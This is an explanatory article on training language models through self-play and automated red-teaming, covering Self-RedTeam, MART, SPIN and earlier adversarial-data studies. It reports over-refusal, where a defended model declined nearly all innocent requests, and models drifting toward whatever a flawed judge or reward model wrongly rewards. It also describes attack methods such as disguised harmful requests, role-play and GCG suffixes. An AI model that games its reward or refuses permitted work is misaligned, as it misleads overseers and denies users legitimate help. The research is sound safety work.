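# Training language models against themselves with few human labels

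## What is self-adversarial training, and where do people come in?

Self-adversarial training improves a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by setting copies of it against each other. One copy writes something meant to make another fail, such as a deceptive request, a hard problem or a rival answer. The other copy responds, some kind of judge decides how well it did, and training adjusts one copy or both. This is a form of self-play, in which a model's opponent or task-setter is a copy or earlier version of itself, or another model that developers train alongside it. Much of the interest comes from the cost of the standard methods, which need people to write and grade large numbers of examples. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supply of such examples now limits progress.

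In one round of safety training, a copy of the model called the attacker, whose job is to cause failures, receives a seed prompt, which is an existing request for it to rewrite. If the seed is a harmless request for a program that reads public government files, the attacker rewrites it to sound like a break-in while still asking for nothing improper. The defender, a second copy that sees only the new wording, either writes the program or refuses. A separate classifier then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. If the defender refused this harmless request, the attacker gains what the defender loses for that mistake. With a harmful seed, the attacker instead disguises the request's purpose and scores if the defender gives a harmful reply. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its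 output, to make whatever earned points in each role more likely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, ran rounds of this kind with a single set of weights in both roles, a method they call Self-RedTeam.

Without the safety setting, the round comes down to a loop of five steps:

1. Generate: one copy writes an attack, a problem or an answer.
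2. Respond: another copy, or the same one in a different role, replies to it.
3. Judge: a person, a trained classifier, a program or the model itself scores the exchange.
4. Filter: a gate discards items unfit for training, for instance garbled problems or near-duplicates.
5. Update: training changes the weights of one role or both, and the loop starts again.

When the first copy writes problems instead of attacks, the two roles are usually called proposer and solver. Yu and colleagues describe the loop in three steps (propose, solve, evaluate), but filtering should be a separate step, because without it the model trains on whatever the generator produces. In *GameSmith* (2026), for example, a model writes new two-player games to train on. A game is used only if it passes a replay test and a second, independent implementation of its rules confirms the first.

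### The training methods underneath

The update step nearly always uses one of a few standard methods. All of them start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in text.

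Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate people. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training lowers the loss −log p(y|x), where x is the prompt, y is the human's answer and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer. The loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human answers. The method therefore gives the model answers to copy, but no direct information about which other answers are bad.

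Preference labels fill that gap. A person compares answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that agrees with those choices. The usual assumption is that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this recipe, used about 10,000 demonstrations and then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs.

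Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The model writes its own answers, the reward model or a checking program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A raw score means little without some idea of what to expect on that prompt. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to one question and compares each with the group:

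advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, which makes such ties rarer, but a question that is far too hard or too easy for the model is still wasted. Anyone who builds a self-play loop on GRPO therefore wants problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

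Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use the separate reward model. It keeps the pairs and the formula above but replaces the score r with β·log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)), which measures how much likelier the model now makes an answer than a fixed reference model does. Training widens the gap in this measure between the chosen answer and the rejected one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPIN, a method with a similar form that always uses a demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own earlier answer as the rejected one.

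The reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage, is also used to limit how far training changes the model's outputs. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximise its score without limit tends to find answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty, β·KL(p‖p_ref), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues add that the penalty lowers the risk of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few patterns. Lambert notes that many teams now drop the penalty when they train reasoning models, presumably because a program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned score.

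### Games and their scores

An attacker and a defender play a zero-sum game when their rewards always sum to zero, so that one's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by picking each move at random with equal odds, because an opponent could exploit a player who favored one move. Equilibrium is useful for safety training because a defender who reached it would have no weakness left for a cleverer attacker to find. Liu and colleagues derive a formal guarantee along these lines, but it covers only what the judge counts as a failure. They also concede that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

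Researchers instead mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of test cases, each of which may allow several attempts) on which the defender fails. This rate depends so heavily on the attacks used that it is close to meaningless without its test set. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed on 2.7% of the plainly worded harmful requests in one benchmark and on 86.4% of the disguised ones in another.

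A defender can also lower the rate of harmful replies by making the model refuse everything. Tests that use only attacks would score such a model highly, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues applied a rival defence, LLM-LAT, to a Llama model with eight billion weights, the model gave almost no harmful replies. But on XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent requests with alarming wording, the share of innocent requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

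### Why Go was easier

Self-play is much older than language models; *SPADE* (2026) traces it to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. The most famous success of self-play is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started with random moves and saw no human games. Silver and Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that after three days of playing itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

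Two features of the game made this possible, the first being that every game ends with an exact verdict. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. The rules score the final position as −1, 0 or +1, and that score becomes the training target for every position in the game. No person has to look at the games, but playing them took far more computing hardware than learning from them. The team used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and 64 to train the network. An exact verdict also allows an exact test of progress. AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after it had beaten the best one so far by a margin of 55%, a requirement that AlphaZero later dropped.

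The other feature is that the opponent, as a copy, is always about as strong as the player, so the games stay hard enough to teach something and easy enough to win sometimes. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this "a perfect curriculum", which overstates it a little. *MAESTRO* (2023) points out that self-play can go in circles when a player forgets how to beat its earlier versions, much as a rock-paper-scissors player might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions, but then many games are against opponents that are far too weak.

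Open-ended language has no such referee. No rule determines which of two condolence letters is better, or whether a refusal was prudent or silly. *SPADE* lists sparse rewards and an environment made of unrestricted language among the obstacles to moving self-play from board games to language models. The lack of a referee also weakens the second advantage of Go. In mathematics, a proposer can gauge a task's difficulty by how often the solver succeeds. Yu and colleagues observe that creative writing has no clear measure of success, so there is no clear measure of difficulty either, and the tasks may swing between trivial and hopelessly hard.

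A language model can replace the human judge, but it judges some kinds of examples poorly. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples chosen to mislead a judge with length, formatting or a confident tone. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, and rose to between 64% and 84% when the models were given a written scoring guide, or rubric. The sample is small and deliberately hard, so these results don't measure accuracy in everyday judging. They still matter for self-play, because a model in training will drift towards whatever its judge wrongly rewards, and will end up producing hard cases like these.

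*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play work on language models concerns code and mathematics, where programs can check answers, and the literature survey by Yu and colleagues finds the same concentration. In other fields, people are still needed to judge the answers.

### Where human labels enter

Human judgement can enter the loop at six points: demonstrations, seed prompts, the judge's training data, example problems, written principles and the final evaluation.

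Demonstrations are the easiest human contribution to notice, since someone has to write each answer. They are often used before self-play begins, in the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Seed prompts seem like a smaller contribution, but they can carry labels too. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from an existing collection, half labeled harmful and half benign, and their attacker loses points if its rewrite of a seed no longer matches the label. Seeds also affect variety. Yu and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 requests and estimated how many distinct kinds each contained. The most varied set from an unseeded model scored 12.0. Seeding with a pool of 175 tasks raised the score to as much as 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. The score doesn't measure the quality of the requests, but the gain in variety took only 175 tasks.

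The human labels behind the judge are easier to overlook. A safety classifier or reward model has learned from labelled examples, so a training loop that collects no labels of its own still depends on those earlier ones, including their mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of judgements on mathematical solutions made carefully by trained annotators.

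Example problems matter most in proposer–solver training, where a few human-written problems can show the proposer what a useful one looks like. That approach is meant to escape a limit that *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) identifies: people write only so many prompts, and the difficulty of those prompts caps what a model can learn from them. Written principles are an even more compact form of human input. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a short list of rules. Ordinary instructions for a model judge are human input too. Lambert reprints a set that tells the judge not to favour longer answers or the answer that comes first, and both rules reflect human decisions about what good judging is.

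The last stage where people come in is evaluation. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents without human-written tasks, demonstrations or reward labels, then measures them by the success criteria of existing benchmarks. These labels don't affect the model's weights if developers only report the scores, but they become part of training once developers use the scores to decide which version to keep or when to stop.

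"No new labels" is thus a much weaker claim than "no human labels at all". It means that people make no new judgements during the loop, though the loop may reuse old ones at any of the six points. Chen and colleagues, for example, claim that SPIN needs no additional human data, but it cannot run without a set of demonstrations. The stronger claim would require a model fresh from pretraining, tasks that nobody wrote and a judge that relies on no labelled examples. AlphaGo Zero came close, since its only human input was the rules of Go, but a language model has at least learned from text that people wrote.

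Human labels can also influence a model indirectly, through another model it imitates. In *GameSmith*, the student is a base model, fixed code scores its games, and no labels appear in its own training. But most of its improvement came from imitating the play of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which raised the student's average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. According to Lambert, the training of Qwen3-32B mirrored a recipe whose final stage includes reward models for general preferences, so some human preferences may well have reached the student through Qwen3-32B.

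## How did models take over the attacker's work from people?

An attacker has to write an input that might cause a failure, then decide whether it did. In the loops that researchers built around 2019, people did both. Within about four years, models had taken over much of the work of writing the inputs. Deciding whether they caused failures was harder to hand over, and the models that did it were trained on people's earlier decisions.

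### People against a classifier

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) borrowed a build-and-break format from secure programming. The defender was a classifier that sorts messages into safe and offensive, trained on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers scored a point for each message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. After collecting 1,000 offensive messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had workers attack the new version, running three rounds in total.

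The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to get past the original classifier as well as the newest one, but that explains little of the fall, since the original rarely caught something the newest had missed (less than 1% of the time). The attacks also became subtler. The team asked other workers to write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. Of those messages, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 1.2% of the third-round attacks. Workers who couldn't rely on swearing turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that take some knowledge of the world to recognise.

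As the classifier became more robust, the share of its alarms that were correct on the original Wikipedia test fell from 85% to 71%, although it caught slightly more of the offensive comments. Its robustness also didn't carry over well to a new kind of attack. When workers could add their message to a snippet of conversation, so that an innocent sentence became hurtful in context, their average score against the third-round classifier went back up to 2.89.

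People did all the labelling here. A worker's own opinion was enough to label a message offensive. The training and test sets also needed 27,000 safe messages, and two workers had checked each one.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research applied the same loop to a setting where even one failure counts as a catastrophe. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character gets injured. The group chose injuries because ordinary contractors can recognise them, and started from 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction.

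Three kinds of attack followed. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand, which gave 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then paraphrased the successful ones into 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The paraphrases were a first step towards using a model as the attacker, but people still had to label every one. They judged that only 21% of the paraphrases described an injury, and even among the handwritten snippets only 46% did.

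In a test on 100,033 new snippets from ordinary stories, the finished classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed 2. With so few misses, even a test this large can't show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary inputs. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to a strict threshold, which blocked any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters found the remaining text about as good as unfiltered text.

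Its effect on attackers was easier to measure. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The failures they found in the final classifier also tended to be milder, with an injury implied rather than described. But the researchers found more blatant failures when they attacked the classifier themselves, so the contractors' times probably make it look safer than it was.

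The team also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but gave up because they had no good way to reward it. A successful attack had to describe a real injury that the classifier missed, and no automatic method could recognise one. Any model that could do so reliably would be a better classifier than the defender, so it would make sense to use it as the defender. The team instead rewarded the attacker for text on which two differently trained classifiers disagreed. The attacker often produced harmless text that one of them wrongly flagged, and its output collapsed into a narrow range.

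### Models that imitate human attackers

Without a reward, a model can learn to attack from examples that people have already written and judged. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, did this for models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They trained a question generator on 10,000 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to defeat earlier models. The generator receives a passage and an answer and writes a question to match.

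Each question is written to fit an answer chosen beforehand, which serves as its label, but the two don't always match. When the researchers checked 30 questions from a generator trained only on the adversarial set, 23% were faulty, most often because of such a mismatch. Adding the ordinary questions to the generator's training data cut this to about 7%. The researchers then used six question-answering models to catch some of the remaining errors. They kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer. They also kept it if at least two agreed on any answer, correcting the label where necessary, and discarded the rest.

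The team then tested the resulting models against live crowdworkers, who were assigned at random and paid a bonus for each question that defeated the model. Workers beat a model trained on ordinary and human adversarial questions 17.6% of the time. Training first on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on the human ones halved that rate to 8.8%. A model trained with another 1.5 million synthetic questions from other passages did worse, at 12.3%. The synthetic questions also couldn't replace the human ones. On one of the adversarial tests, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 21.2 points lower, out of 100, than a model trained on human data. Filtering the synthetic questions and using a larger set reduced the gap to 6.6 points.

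The generator had produced more attacks, but people had still supplied the pattern for them. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested how much that pattern matters. The researchers used ANLI, a collection of puzzles in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. People had written the statements over three rounds to fool successively stronger models. The researchers trained generators on the first round only, added the generated attacks to a classifier's training data, and tested the classifier on all three rounds.

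| Added to training on human round-1 attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word swaps (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word swaps (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation steered towards the right label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The paper's headline gains, to 50.1%, 43.4% and 40.2%, are for the better of two generators in each round. One learns to write a statement for a given passage and label. The other adds a small classifier that nudges each word towards the intended label. With either generator, the gains are large for a method that needs no new human attacks. But random guessing among three options would score 33%, and even the improved classifier gets most of the later attacks wrong.

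Word swaps, which replace influential words with plausible substitutes, made the classifier worse on the first two rounds and slightly better on the third. Bad labels don't explain this, even though changing one word can change whether a statement follows from a passage. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each of several methods, the labels were right for 51% of TextFooler's word swaps and only 39% of direct imitation's examples, yet direct imitation helped. The word swaps weren't too easy, either, since TextFooler's fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, against 76% for direct imitation.

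The remaining explanation is that the generated attacks don match the way people attack. Human attackers make larger edits and learn from one another's successes. A classifier trained on word swaps presumably learns to resist a trick that people seldom use, and loses some accuracy on the tricks they do use. A control experiment also suggests this. When the researchers trained the direct-imitation generator on ordinary puzzles instead of human attacks, accuracy fell to 22.9% on the first round and 28.1% on the second. They say they don't fully understand why the usual signs of a good attack predict so little.

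With about 1,000 human attacks instead of the full 16,900, the generator still improved the classifier's accuracy on the two later rounds, to roughly 36% on each, but accuracy on the first round dropped below its starting point. The method as a whole used more than 1,000 labels, because the classifier had already trained on the entire first round. The later rounds also came from the existing collection, so nobody attacked the improved classifiers directly, whereas Bartolo's crowdworkers did.

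In these two studies, people wrote the original attacks. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-3.5 write prompts in each round that might draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. A small OpenAI model called ada learned to tell these from prompts that were merely contentious. A person still labelled each new prompt, and the harmful ones that ada had missed went back to GPT-3.5 as examples to imitate. GPT-3.5's weights never changed, so it could improve only through better examples.

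People only had to curate 150 prompts to begin with and then label 250 generated ones over five rounds. Ada's accuracy rose from 44% to 80% after training on the curated prompts and to 98.1% after the five rounds, while GPT-4 scored 85%. These figures call for some caution, because no whole number of correct answers out of the stated 100 test prompts gives 98.1%, and because the paper describes the harmful test prompts as ones that GPT-4 had failed to detect, so the comparison with GPT-4 is hardly fair. O'Neill and colleagues also found that their attacker kept returning to a narrow range of prompts, perhaps because those had worked before.

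### Classifiers as judges

By then another group had also automated the judging. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions for another, and a classifier checked the replies for offensive content. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The researchers tried several ways of producing the questions, from simple prompting to reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the classifier's score was the attacker's reward, and a KL penalty like the one used in ordinary preference training kept the attacker close to its starting point.

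Using a separate classifier to judge a chatbot's replies avoids much of the difficulty that Ziegler's team couldn't overcome. Their defender was itself a classifier, so it was already the best judge they had. With a chatbot as the defender, the classifier may well recognise bad replies that the chatbot can't reliably avoid writing. The classifier is still trained on human labels, though, and the attacker gets no reward for failures that the classifier misses.

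The automatic search missed attacks that people were still finding. Later the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published 38,961 attacks by people. According to O'Neill and colleagues, that paper, which Perez co-wrote, acknowledges that the automatic attacker favoured certain kinds of attack and never discovered role-play, in which a user asks the chatbot to answer as a character.

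Perez and colleagues looked for failures but left the repair to others. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did both in *MART*, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming. Their employer, Meta, had strong reasons to want this, because more than 350 people had taken part in red teaming its Llama 2 chatbot, in 14 batches over several months. MART starts with two copies of a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model that has been trained to follow instructions but has had little safety training. One copy is trained as the attacker on 1,700 handwritten seed prompts, sorted by topic and style. It learns to write a new prompt of the same kind when given one seed.

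Each round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round.
2. The target, which is the defender here, answers them.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew an unsafe answer go into the attacker's training data, each paired with the earlier prompt it came from.
5. Answers that score well on both counts go into the target's training data.

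The helpfulness score keeps a bare refusal from passing as a good answer. The target normally learns nothing in a given round from a prompt that defeats it, because there is no good answer to copy. It improves on the attacks it already handles, and approaches the others through the attacker's variations. Ge and colleagues worked around this in two of the rounds. In the first, they collected extra answers by putting a safety instruction in front of the prompt. In the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt, so that a prompt that usually defeated the target might still produce one good answer.

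After four rounds, the safety reward model, which had also selected the training data, rated 4.8% of answers to the team's own test prompts as unsafe, down from 31.4%. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The evidence that the model learned to score well on the reward model without becoming equally safe is weak, because ChatGPT, which had no part in this training, shows a similar gap, with 2.9% by the reward model and 5.7% by people. On a separate set of human-written attacks from Anthropic, the human count for MART fell from 12.1% to 4.9%, below the reward model's 6.9%. Llama 2's chatbot, which took far more human effort, was still safer on both sets.

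Helpfulness fell by 3–4% from the first round to the fourth on the team's own test and barely changed on a public one. Neither test focused on harmless requests with alarming wording, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

Training the attacker mattered. When the researchers only showed a fixed model some examples, much as O'Neill's group did, its attacks and the resulting defence were the least successful of any method they compared. Another method, GCG, searches for strings of odd, ungrammatical text to add to a harmful request. Its attacks did best in the first round, but the target soon learned to resist them, and this training did little to protect it against naturally worded attacks. That fits what Sinha's group found about word swaps.

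MART relies on more human work than the roughly 2,000 seed prompts that Ge and colleagues emphasize. Its starting model was trained on 3,852 instruction examples, drawn largely from human-written data, and its two reward models came from the Llama 2 project, which had collected human preference labels. MART removed the need for people to keep writing new attacks. Even the seeds can come partly from machines. *MTSA* (2025), a later multi-round method that uses MART as a baseline, took its attack targets from five existing datasets, three of them machine-written.

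### An opponent that has moved on

MART stopped after four rounds because too few of the attacker's new prompts were drawing unsafe answers to provide material for a fifth. The share that succeeded was 29.7% in the first round and 31.9% in the second, then fell to 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, perhaps from people again.

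Some of that decline reflects real improvement, since the target also became safer on prompts that the attacker hadn't written. But alternating rounds also put the attacker at a disadvantage. In round two, for example, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target answers, and both models then train on the results. Each model therefore enters round three trained against the other's previous version. The target's update may have fixed the weaknesses that the attacker just learned to exploit, and may have introduced others that the attacker won't discover until it has written another batch. MART's success rates can't separate this effect from a reduction in the target's weaknesses.

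This affects human attackers less, because they can adjust after every attempt. Ziegler's contractors watched the classifier's score change as they edited, and partway through the collection, the researchers replaced the classifier with one trained on the earlier attacks. Shorter rounds are one remedy for model attackers too. Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam makes the rounds as short as possible by updating the attacker and defender roles together after every batch.

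## Can a model improve by learning to beat its own earlier answers?

When a prompt defeated MART's target model, the model usually had no good answer to copy. SPIN, Chen and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by using only prompts that already come with a human answer. Its opponent is the model's own previous version, which answers the same prompts and doesn't write attacks.

SPIN starts from a model that has already learned from the human answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each round then has three steps:

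1. The current model writes an answer to every prompt.
2. Each of these answers forms a pair with the human answer to the same prompt.
3. Training widens the gap between the two answers in the human answer's favour, and the resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

Nobody judges the pairs. The human answer wins every time, even when the model's own answer happens to be better.

### Two players in one model

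Chen and colleagues derive the training loss from a game. The first player assigns a score f(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x, and aims to score human answers higher than the old model's. It minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the human answer's score minus the old model's. This loss barely falls further once the gap is large, whereas maximising the gap directly could make the scores grow without limit.

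The second player tries to write answers that the first will score highly. It maximises the average score minus β·KL(p‖p_old), the same penalty as in ordinary preference training, with the previous round's model as the reference. The best strategy for this player has a known form:

p(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · e^(f(x, y)/β).

Solving for the score gives f(x, y) = β·log(p(y|x) / p_old(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the gap. The score of an answer is then a measure of how much likelier the new model makes it than the old model did, and a single set of weights can play both roles. The loss for one pair becomes

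loss = log(1 + e^−β(g_human − g_old)),

where g is log(p_new / p_old) for the answer in question.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss as SPIN, but its pairs come from people or a stronger model comparing two answers, and its reference model stays fixed. SPIN makes its own pairs and updates its reference model every round. Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, partly because SPIN also works with other convex, decreasing losses. With the logistic loss they used, however, a round of SPIN amounts to direct preference optimisation on pairs that nobody had to label.

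At the start of a round, the new model is an exact copy of the old one, so both values of g are 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If training then makes the human answer twice as likely and the old answer half as likely, the difference between the two values of g becomes 1.386. Multiplying this by β = 0.1, the value used in all but the last round, gives 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. To halve the original loss, the ratio of the human answer's probability to the old answer's would have to grow by a factor of about 6,700. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, 200-token answers would reach this ratio if each token's probability rose by about 2% in the human answer and fell by about 2% in the old one.

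In the last round, Chen and colleagues raised β to 5.0. The same doubling and halving would then reduce the loss to about 0.001, so moving further would gain almost nothing. A large β therefore keeps the new model close to the old one.

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the human answer. If training halves the probability of the human answer and cuts the old answer's probability to an eighth of what it was, the loss is again 0.626.

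### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that a model can't improve on this loss once its answers have the same distribution as the human ones. At that point, every pair is just as likely to occur with its two answers swapped. Because the loss is convex, any change that lowers it on one version of the pair raises it on the other by at least as much, so the average can't fall below ln 2, its value at the start of the round. If the distributions still differ, the model can do better for some value of β. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the human distribution exactly.

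The choice of β matters more than this suggests. For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues show that a fully trained round would give

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_human / p_old)^(1/β).

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time and the old model chooses it 50% of the time. With β = 1, the new model would match people by choosing A 60% of the time. With β = 5 it would move only to 52%, and with β = 0.1 it would overshoot to 98%. Each full round multiplies the remaining error (in log-odds) by 1 − 1/β, so repeated rounds approach the human distribution only if β is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues present the formula as further evidence that SPIN converges, but they ran most of their rounds with β = 0.1. SPIN presumably still worked because they used a small learning rate and made only two passes over the data, which would have stopped training far short of the minimum of the loss.

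The demonstrations therefore limit how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A Go program can learn to beat every human player, but a model trained with SPIN can at best produce answers indistinguishable from its demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum, so any advantage of SPIN must come from getting closer to it in practice. To surpass the demonstrations, a model would need a target that improves as the model does. Some methods have the model grade its own answers for this purpose, but they then rely on a less dependable judge.

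### What four rounds gained

In early 2024, Chen and colleagues experimented with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B with seven billion weights that had already been fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations. They took 50,000 prompts from those conversations, so the model saw no new demonstrations. They ran four rounds, which took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 chips, and tested the model on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Results for three of them appear below, with the average of all six.

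| | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| Round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| Round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| Round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| Round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |

The average score rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 in the next three. More than three-quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. On MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

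SPIN improved the model more than further imitation of the demonstrations did, as another pass of supervised fine-tuning lowered the base model's average to 57.23. Generating new answers also helped, since extra passes over the first round's pairs never reached the level of the second round. By that round, SPIN had also outscored the 61.31 average of a model trained by direct preference optimisation on about 62,000 pairs compared by GPT-4. But the GPT-4 comparisons still added information that the demonstrations lacked. When Chen and colleagues trained on them after the fourth round of SPIN, the average rose to 64.05 and the TruthfulQA score rose by about five points.

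Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human, but the conversations come from UltraChat, a collection produced with OpenAI's Turbo models. In this experiment, SPIN could therefore at best match those models' answers to these prompts. It needed no new feedback from a stronger model because a stronger model had already written the answers. The results show that a small model learned more from a stronger model's answers than it had by imitation alone, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, that the method turns weak models into strong ones.

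In one of the paper's examples, the base model was asked how Horsham's economic growth compares with that of nearby towns. It cited "the given material", although the question came with none. The demonstration said it had no access to the latest data and suggested official sources. After three rounds, the model had learned to open by saying that it lacked recent data, as the demonstration did, but then gave precise growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report.

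### Why the signal fades

SPIN's gains shrink partly because the old model's answers come to resemble the human ones. If the two answers in a pair are identical, training changes their probabilities equally, so the gap between their scores stays at zero, the loss stays at ln 2, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, argue that when this happens throughout the data, every setting of the weights gives the same SPIN loss and training becomes unstable.

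Their argument requires the answers to match pair by pair, not just to have the same distribution. A model and a person might use the same ten greetings equally often and still choose different ones on most occasions. In that case, the proof by Chen and colleagues implies that the loss rises if the model moves away from the shared distribution. Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss as a difference between two logistic losses instead of the logistic loss of a difference, and in their version, matching distributions would make the loss flat.

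With SPIN's actual loss, the average push on the model fades over successive rounds. At the start of a round, each pair of different greetings pushes the model towards one and away from the other as strongly as in any earlier round. But the pushes from many pairs increasingly cancel out, and with limited data, much of what remains is noise. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a paper by much the same team as *SPACE*, likewise links unstable training to the vanishing advantage of the human answers.

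Two studies have rerun SPIN and compared it with a proposed replacement. Wang and colleagues tested their method, also called SPACE, on ten benchmarks, starting from either the original Mistral-7B or the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues had used. In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu (2026) tested the method of that name on summaries, using ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference written in advance. Scores are comparable only within each pair of rows.

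| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SPIN | 44.00 | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 | – |
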